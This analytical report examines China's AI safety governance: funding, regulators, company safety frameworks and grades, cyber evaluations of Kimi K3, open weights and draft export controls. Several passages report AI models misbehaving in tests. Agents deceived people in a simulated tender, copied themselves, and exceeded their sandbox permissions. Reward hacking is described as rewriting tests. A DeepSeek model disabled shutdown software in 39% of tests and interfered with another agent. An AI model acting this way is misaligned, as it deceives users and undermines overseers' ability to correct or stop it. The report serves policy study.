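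The government runs a separate national programme for next-generation AI. Its organisers check applications together with the foundation and limit how many projects a lead scientist may hold, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"*. A professor may therefore have to give up another project to take on a safety project, even when public money is available.

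These calls don't allow a reliable estimate of the share of public AI research money that goes to safety, because they sort projects by field or method. Any estimate would also depend heavily on what counts as safety. If a programme spent 1% of its budget on work labelled as safety and another 10% on interpretability, its safety share would be 1% or 11%, depending on whether interpretability counted. Safety work at the Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT also draws on the general budgets of institutions that mostly do other things, and local governments' contributions are even harder to separate.

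Over four decades the foundation has supported about 880,000 projects with 460.8 billion yuan, according to ORCA's *News in China*, an average of roughly 520,000 yuan each. It would take some 270 grants of that size to match Britain's £15 million alignment fund, at about 9.5 yuan to the pound. Grants are probably larger now, so fewer would be needed. China could easily afford such a fund, and a dedicated one would be much clearer evidence of its priorities than the present calls.

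Private money is scarcer in China than in the West. Nick Corvino argues in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* that independent safety work there has "basically no money", and that this holds the field back more than ideology does. The Charity Law puts charities under the party's leadership. Most large donors prefer established causes such as education. Another law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. Many Chinese non-profits that used to get 80–90% of their funds from abroad now get about that share from domestic sources.

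Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Corvino puts Western donations for AI safety at $250–600 million a year. If Chinese donors gave AI safety the same share of their donations as this is of the American total, they would provide only about $9–23 million a year. The comparison is rough because the figures are from different years and some of the Western donors aren't American.

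The lack of private money is little evidence of Beijing's view of AI, since both laws date from 2016 and were meant to control civil society. But it makes public spending more important. In the United States, a young researcher can join a small non-profit and pursue an idea the government considers fanciful. In China, Corvino writes, most people who want to do the same have to persuade a university or a state institute first.

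### How much of a supervision system exists

Supervising dangerous AI would require people who can test models, an agreed standard for failure, and an official who can act when a model fails. China now has the testers, and the CAC can already keep a public service off the market. But the published rules don't define what counts as failing on weapons knowledge or loss of control.

TC260's safety working group is the most promising link between the testers and the regulators. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, runs the Shanghai AI Lab. AI Safety in China lists vice-chairmen from CAICT, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also proposed that countries recognise each other's test results, which would be difficult unless Chinese tests covered the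 same dangers as foreign ones.

So far these connections are mostly between people. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA as an engagement platform rather than the supervision system the party had promised, and that description is still fair. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a survey of that year's conference in Shanghai, found that regulators were still focused mainly on information security and political content. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI, which suggests that it does not clearly have that authority now.

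Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that neither China nor the United States has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. But the CAC could already ask CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab to run the biological-weapons test that Ng suggested, so a lack of expertise will be a poor excuse if it still requires no such test by the party's 2029 deadline.

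## How Chinese developers handle frontier risks

The CAC does not yet require tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control, so Chinese developers decide for themselves whether to run them and what to do if a model fails. The five developers that matter most here are DeepSeek, which is the best known abroad; Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad; and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops its models in a research unit called Seed.

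### Promises, with and without thresholds

Zhipu has made the most specific promise. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory agreed to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a framework defining when a model's risks became intolerable. Signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Zhipu had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This broke a promise made by the company, not by the Chinese government.

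In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, an association with close ties to CAICT, launched a set of domestic commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests ("red-teaming"), protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments are vaguer than the Seoul ones and don't include a promise to stop if a model does badly in its tests, so a company could keep all of them and still release that model.

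The framework that the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in 2025 is the closest Chinese counterpart to what Zhipu promised in Seoul. It defines "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings). To judge how close a model is to a line, testers look at where people will use it, who might cause harm with it and which of its capabilities would make that possible. For a coding agent, these might be open internet access, a criminal gang and the skill to break into a company's network. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend work on it or keep it from users. But a state-backed laboratory and a consultancy wrote the framework, and it binds a company only if the company adopts it. By June 2026 neither Alibaba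 nor DeepSeek had published a framework of any kind.

### What the companies publish

Developers may test more than they disclose. SemiAnalysis searched for published safety results on 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only nine models, about 1%, had public results by launch day.

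The researchers counted a result only if it included a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, bypassed safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, and only for the exact model tested. A company that released one model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%, even if the other nine behaved the same way. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, and stressed that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test. Even if a looser definition made the share five times as high, outsiders would still have no results for about four releases in five.

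DeepSeek's public documentation, for example, did not count. DeepSeek writes there that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk, but a customer cannot learn from this whether a particular model passed the evaluations.

The companies' researchers are sometimes more candid in their technical papers. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that is often critical of Beijing, searched these papers for security incidents in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed a company's internal systems. None reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outside party.

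Reuters came to a similar conclusion after examining more than 200 documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself, but it found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of what they were allowed to do. In a simulated business tender, for example, agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities, and lied more when told to try again. Researchers had designed many of these experiments to provoke failures. Scott Singer pointed out that real incidents in China might not become public.

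### How outside experts grade them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Seven experts read the evidence on each company and gave it a grade from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. The nine don't include Moonshot or ByteDance. The table compares the three Chinese companies with the best and the worst of the nine.

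| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic (US) | Mistral (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ | F |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |

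Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, the area closest to what Chinese regulators check, and scored higher than Meta there. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than their own leadership, and described complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

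The Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an overall grade of D in winter 2025. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu had started to share more about how it assesses risks, but the reviewers still considered disclosures across the industry inadequate.

The index favours companies that disclose a lot. Some of its indicators measure whether a company has signed foreign codes, such as the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, or answered the institute's own survey, which Zhipu did and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A Chinese company that tested carefully but told only its regulator would get a poor grade. Several of the experts have campaigned publicly about extreme risks from AI, which may make them harsher graders, though they grade all the companies harshly. The experts include Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing institute that tests models for the city, so the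 grades don't reflect only Western views.

### What the models do in tests

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer discloses nothing. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack or to persuade to ignore their safeguards, and they repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

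The most detailed public test of a Chinese model's cyber skills came in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3. In the first of two exercises described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

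The second exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the results suggest more danger to small, badly protected organisations than to well-guarded ones.

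K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the exercise doesn't compare the safeguards on the two countries' models. It does show that about a week after its launch, a Chinese model with some real ability to attack networks had no effective safeguards against doing so.

Moonshot can restrict a model when it has a reason to. An earlier CAISI evaluation found its Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese training data may again explain part of this, but the pattern would also fit a company that puts its effort into the restrictions its home regulator checks.

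CAISI has an interest in finding Chinese products inferior, because its evaluations serve an American plan that aims to secure the country's lead in AI as well as to assess foreign models. Its estimates of the capability gap are somewhat larger than the Chinese ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. The K3 results are harder to dismiss because a British institute shared the work and one of the two exercises uses a public benchmark that others can repeat.

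### A Chinese monitor of frontier risk

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which monitors models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduced the first report in 2025, called the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

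The platform's risk index combines tests of a model's dangerous abilities, such as solving hard virology problems, with tests of its safety, such as refusing harmful requests. The index rises with ability and falls with safety, so it can rise even when a company improves its safeguards, if the model's abilities grow faster.

Concordia AI found in its report on the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. One possible reason is that refusal training carries over to new kinds of misuse but does not help against loss of control, which can begin with an innocent request if an agent deceives its user or exceeds its authority to complete the task.

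On 12 August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform only on 19 July, and if that version uses harder tests or different scoring, part of the rise may come from the change in method. The platform also covers foreign developers, so a general rise wouldn't show that Chinese companies in particular had become more careless. Concordia's ties to Chinese institutions make such unflattering results more credible than flattering ones would be.

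### New caution since August 2026

Four Chinese developers became visibly more careful within about three months, starting with Zhipu. On 14 August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu let vetted security partners evaluate the model during that time and published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register for lasting access to their strongest cyber models.

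A two-week delay puts a company at some disadvantage in a market where rivals release new models all the time. But Zhipu fixed the length in advance, so the review looks more like time to fix problems than a test the model might fail. Zhipu did not say what result would have led it to withhold the weights.

Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months after K3. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and simulated training tasks, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own cyber benchmark, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. No outsider has verified the figures. Even if they are right, the model scored almost nine-tenths as high as that version and still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot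 slowed the growth in its models' offensive cyber skills but did not reverse it.

Moonshot also said that, as a principle, it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest to a published threshold among the companies' recent statements, but it rises as competitors' models improve. If the leading closed model could shut down a power grid, Moonshot could release an open model that was nearly as capable and still follow the principle.

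In October, ByteDance's Seed laboratory created a department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness, whose head reports directly to Seed's chief, Wu Yonghui. The department is to make agents safer and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it plans to work with outside testers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Chinese media described Seed as the country's first frontier laboratory with a separate department for this work, because others had left safety to the company-wide compliance system. In August, ByteDance had set up another "data and safety" department, which mainly sources, cleans and checks training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026).

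ByteDance's new AI safety department started a worldwide search for 10 researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That is few for a company of ByteDance's size, though staff from two existing teams are also moving over. ByteDance has also promised the department computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. That promise is more valuable than the hiring. Outsiders can judge the department better once it has published an evaluation or delayed a product.

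DeepSeek uses technical methods to try to limit "reward hacking", in which an agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, according to an October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. For example, an agent that must make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. OpenAI considered reward hacking a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face, and researchers at Alibaba concluded in June that it was "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective", according to Colville.

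Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including ones about blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of the tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2%. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

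The difference between 39% and 2% suggests that the model usually follows a clear instruction but doesn't allow shutdown by default. A careful operator could add the instruction to every task, though even 2% would be many cases in a system that runs millions of tasks. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so it had little reason to favour the company. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour could be better or worse.

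### Why open weights weaken later safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, suspend suspicious accounts, and quickly replace the model when somebody finds a way around its safeguards. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else runs, and whoever runs that copy can train it further to remove its built-in refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for the resulting risks.

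Zhipu's two weeks of testing could therefore help only with the faults the testers found in time. Moonshot's method should last longer because a user can't simply switch on a skill the model never learned, though someone with the right data and enough computing power could still teach the model that skill. A model with three trillion parameters is also too big for an ordinary computer, which deters some amateurs, but they can rent a copy from a cloud company.

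The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models by much more on safety than on capability. The developer of a closed model could partly make up for such a gap with filters and monitoring. The Chinese models have worse built-in safety than closed models, even though an open-weight model needs better built-in safety to be equally safe in use.

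The Chinese case for releasing open models is also partly about safety. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that few people maintain. Small companies and poorer countries can't always get access to the best closed models, so they may be defenceless without an open one. The argument is strongest while Chinese models are several months behind, because defenders will have had time to use the leading models to find and fix the flaws that an open model could exploit. But the leading American developers restrict access to their strongest cyber models, so a Chinese copy might be the first version that criminals can use without registering with anyone.

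There are also political arguments for keeping models open. Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes, and open models support China's claim to treat AI as a public good. They have put Chinese technology in products around the world and may make the people who build on it friendlier to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*.

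The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes a darker view of the same facts. Its 20 November report called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, supported by state policy and capital. The committee compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and wants to build an American alternative, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its account of a single strategy also fits badly with what Chinese laboratory leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote part of Asia Society's survey of the Shanghai conference. They said the government was not pressuring them on whether to release weights, and that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons.

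### Three explanations of weak practice

Chinese companies may do little about frontier risks because the state hasn't asked them to. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as an obligation to the regulator rather than a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was largely missing from their priorities. This explains well why their models censor political answers in Chinese, why the companies earn their best grades on harms that the rules cover, and why hardly any of them publish tests that no rule requires.

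State demand explains the recent changes less well. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 before the CAC publicly warned about frontier models in September, and ByteDance set up its department without any known order to do so. Moonshot made its announcement about a week after the government proposed export controls on AI-driven malware technology, so the company may have been anticipating a rule. Companies could also have received private instructions, in which case state demand would explain both the new caution and the earlier lack of it.

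A second explanation is **a lack of computing power**. Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai argued that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing, and that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. The shortage is real. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Testing agents thoroughly also takes a lot of computing power, because testers must run long tasks many times.

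US export controls on chips probably explain why some tests are small better than they explain why results are missing. Writing a risk framework takes no chips, and publishing the results of tests already run takes almost none. The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's study also had enough computing power to release 857 models. Mistral, which faces no such controls, came last in the safety index. The people who blame the controls would benefit if Washington loosened them.

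**Commercial pressure** is the third explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the haste. According to Graylin, text chatbots earn little in China, so developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies for making money from free models but says it is uncertain whether they will work in the long term. A company in that position has strong reason to avoid releasing its model a few months after a rival's or making it refuse tasks that the rival's will do.

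But customers can also give companies a reason to work on everyday reliability. Seed's staff reportedly see alignment as a condition for using models on a large scale, because no business wants an agent that deletes its files or attacks its suppliers. Customer demand gives companies much less reason to pay for tests of biological weapons knowledge, since the victims of an attack would mostly be people who never bought the product.

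The lack of a state requirement seems the most important of the three, because if every company had to run the same tests, careful companies would also be at less of a commercial disadvantage to domestic rivals. They would still compete with foreign companies, but the filing system already imposes costs on Chinese companies that foreign ones don't have, and the industry has grown anyway.

### Company choices and state intentions

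A company's carelessness is poor evidence of what its government wants. xAI and Mistral failed the same safety index as DeepSeek, and few people would infer from this that the US and French governments are indifferent to catastrophe. New precautions are equally hard to interpret. ByteDance may want to reassure foreign customers, attract researchers or respond to pressure from a regulator, and its announcement would look the same in each case.

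DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, so a state shareholder could ask it for a safety framework without any new law. But Graylin doesn't say how large the stake is or which part of the state holds it. If the holder is a local investment fund, it might care only about growth.

The government's decisions about the companies are more informative. It allowed them to distribute DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 openly, and Tech Policy Press concludes from this that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. But officials could have accepted these three models because they trailed the American ones, and still have been worried about later models. They may also have had no good way to judge the danger in the short time before a release.

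The state also limits what companies may reveal. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, saying all of them were already public. It later removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases, according to Colville. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so officials may know about failures in Chinese laboratories that have not been made public.

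## Growth targets, chips and calls for caution

Some officials hear about failures in Chinese laboratories, but their government has also set deadlines for AI to be in use almost everywhere. Critics take those deadlines as a sign that Beijing doesn't mean its warnings about AI.

### What the plans promise

The State Council set the first national goals in July 2017, in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan in 2025 and 1 trillion yuan in 2030.

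The plan worked mostly by redirecting money the state was already spending. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese authorities had been setting up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year, and the plan steered these funds towards AI. Provinces and cities that wanted to become national AI centres then offered subsidies and built research parks.

In August 2025 the State Council added adoption targets under the name "AI Plus". It wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

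The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is less exact about AI. Its main target in this area covers the whole digital economy, whose core industries should produce 12.5% of GDP by 2030. The Central Committee's recommendations for the plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, but give no figure.

Some of these documents also contain promises about safety, and the two sets of deadlines are worth comparing:

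| Deadline | Growth and adoption | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | First AI laws and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI *anquan* (2017 plan) |
| 2027 | 70% penetration | None |
| 2029 | None | AI *anquan* supervision system (Third Plenum) |
| 2030 | 90% penetration; industry above 1 trillion yuan; world's main innovation centre | More complete laws and norms (2017 plan) |
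| 2035 | Intelligent economy and society | None |

The industry ministry estimated in January 2026 that China's AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, five years ahead of plan, though the figure depends on what the ministry counts as AI. It is harder to judge whether China met its legal goal for 2025. The CAC's rules on chatbots and labels may be enough, but China still has no general AI law.

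Nobody can say how close China is to the 70% target, because the State Council did not specify whether it meant people, companies or devices. One large industry, catering, appears to be well short of it. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, cites a Chinese news outlet's estimate that 15% of the industry uses AI, with 50% expected by 2028.

### The drive for domestic chips

The government supports domestic chipmakers with money and a protected market. The third round of its main semiconductor fund, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, and a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered some unfinished ones to remove foreign chips already installed.

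Officials have also discouraged private companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. The H200 was harder to refuse because it was much better than anything Huawei could offer. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to Reuters, Chinese officials told customs agents in January to keep the H200 out, then approved a first batch for a few large companies. This looks like rationing, which would let the leading developers keep up while leaving Huawei most of the market.

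China still depends heavily on foreign hardware. Engineers told Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Developers therefore train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware through partners abroad. Huawei tries to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that wants AI development to be more cautious, puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's. According to a Lawfare article, "basically every AI researcher" its writers met in China complained of a shortage.

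Turning away better chips during a shortage slows Chinese AI, at least for a few years. Beijing has therefore shown that it will give up some speed for *anquan*, here meaning a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off. This rules out the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which growth always comes first, but it doesn't show that Beijing would give up speed for fear of losing control of AI.

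### Does regulation follow the economy?

Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offer the best-known explanation of when Beijing puts growth first. They argue that leaders loosen the rules when they feel technologically weak and need growth, and tighten them when they feel strong. They trace this cycle of control and growth through four periods since 2017.

| Period | How China's position looked | Policy |
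|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States, with growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Ahead in facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines and investigations; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI; more influence for the NDRC |
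| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's success, but with a weak economy | Open, with early signs of tightening |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) softened its rules on generative AI in 2023. Its first draft would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version dropped the strictest demands. The CAC then registered 238 services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

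The present period is a useful test of the two causes because confidence in the technology now favors tighter rules, while the weak economy favors looser ones. Since Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025, Beijing has introduced rules on AI companions and ethics reviews, and in October 2026 it began to monitor technology exports. It tightened policy even though the job market stayed weak, which suggests that confidence in the technology matters more than the economy. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts gave a similar reason for the export measures, saying that China used to import technology and now exports it too, so it has more to protect.

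The dates fit less well than the table suggests. The crackdown started in 2020, when growth had fallen to 2.3%. Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that regulation slowed companies most in 2023, when some held back models for three to six months while they waited for rules and approvals. Yet he counts 2023 as part of a period of loosening. The 2026 measures also respond to a new kind of model, one that can attack computer networks, and Beijing might have acted on that in a bad year too. With only four periods and two causes, it is easy to find a pattern even if there is none.

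If the account is even roughly right, though, safety rules that China's leaders adopt while they feel strong could be among the first things they relax after another shock like ChatGPT.

### The controls on exporting models

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The officials were also considering making the theft or leak of model technology a national security offence, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Less than two weeks later in Shanghai, Xi praised open source.

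Graylin considered three reasons why laboratory leaders in Shanghai had felt no pressure to close their models, despite reports of a planned restriction: they might not have been told about it, agencies might disagree, or the restriction might be narrower than reported. The last explanation now looks the best. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* also predicted that Beijing would treat models differently according to their risk, rather than close them all.

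The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published their draft on 16 October in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies had to start registering such exports at once. They must register when they sell or license the technology abroad or when a foreign owner takes control of it.

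Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes the main AI items, and the ministry's spokesperson explained the exceptions to Xinhua.

| Treatment under the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself; models trained on the most sensitive state data; frontier agents for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure; accurate detectors of deepfakes in cross-border data |
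| Licence needed | The most advanced models; AI that finds software flaws; frontier agents; designs for AI chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Automatic licence | Releasing restricted technology as open source; running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| No licence | Technology already in the public domain; foreign customers' use of a model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) |

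A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three thresholds (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The first is 10^26 computing operations in training. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The second is two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models exceed, including Kimi K3. The third is a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, use, training efficiency or safety. A model could therefore need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world, which makes sense if the rule is meant to protect valuable technology but not if it is meant to guard against dangerous models.

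Much depends on whether officials grant the automatic licences without delay or refusal. The spokesperson promised that companies could export almost as soon as they reported. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. Concordia AI was unworried about the effect on developers, and wrote in the headline of its 29 October brief that the controls were "not the end of open weight". That seems right for the current draft, but officials could later slow down or refuse the licences without writing a new rule.

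The ministry justified the controls as a way to keep AI "under human control" and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ban on AI for malicious code fits that justification well. It also goes further than the voluntary safety frameworks, because it makes certain abilities, including escape and self-copying, grounds for prohibition.

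However, the draft forbids only the export of such systems. A Chinese laboratory could still build one and use it at home, where an escaped agent would be just as hard to stop. The draft is therefore better evidence that Beijing worries about foreigners misusing Chinese AI than that it worries about losing control of the technology.

Other items have little to do with danger. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that chip designs and software for combining different makers' chips carry no risk of misuse, and concludes that the list is meant to preserve China's competitiveness and leverage. Beijing has used the list this way before, adding algorithms in 2020 when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business. The new rule on foreign control would cover cases like Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore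 and agreed to sell itself to Meta before a Chinese security review undid the deal.

The draft may already have changed what companies release. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. Companies may have had other reasons, since Zhipu had held back GLM-5.3 for a security review two months before the draft. ChinaTalk also noticed that the draft gives a developer with a large model nearly ready a perverse incentive to release it before the rules become final, because the controls exempt whatever is already public.

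### Can a public good need a licence?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and nobody can be kept from using it. A published model comes close, since anyone can copy it. A licence lets the state exclude people, so in this strict sense the draft conflicts with China's description of AI as an international public good.

Chinese diplomats probably mean something looser, that all countries should be able to benefit from AI. The draft would still allow most of that. Foreigners could keep the models they have already downloaded and use new ones through an API. They would lose some independence, though, because without the new models' weights they would depend on the Chinese company to keep the service running.

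The spokesperson also promised members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai, easier access to technology for training and joint projects. Preferential access for members is closer to a club benefit than to a public good.

China's draft control list conflicts more sharply with its complaints about Washington. In July, Xi asked other countries not to overstretch the concept of national security. Three months later, his government put solar panel technology and top-ten AI models on the list, which it defended partly on grounds of security. Xi had already told a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. The draft is much milder than the American chip controls, but it follows the same reasoning.

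### Racing and warning at the same time

Some critics argue that the adoption targets alone show China's stated safety concerns are insincere. A government that believed AI might escape human control or help terrorists, they say, would not want agents and smart devices to reach 90% penetration by 2030.

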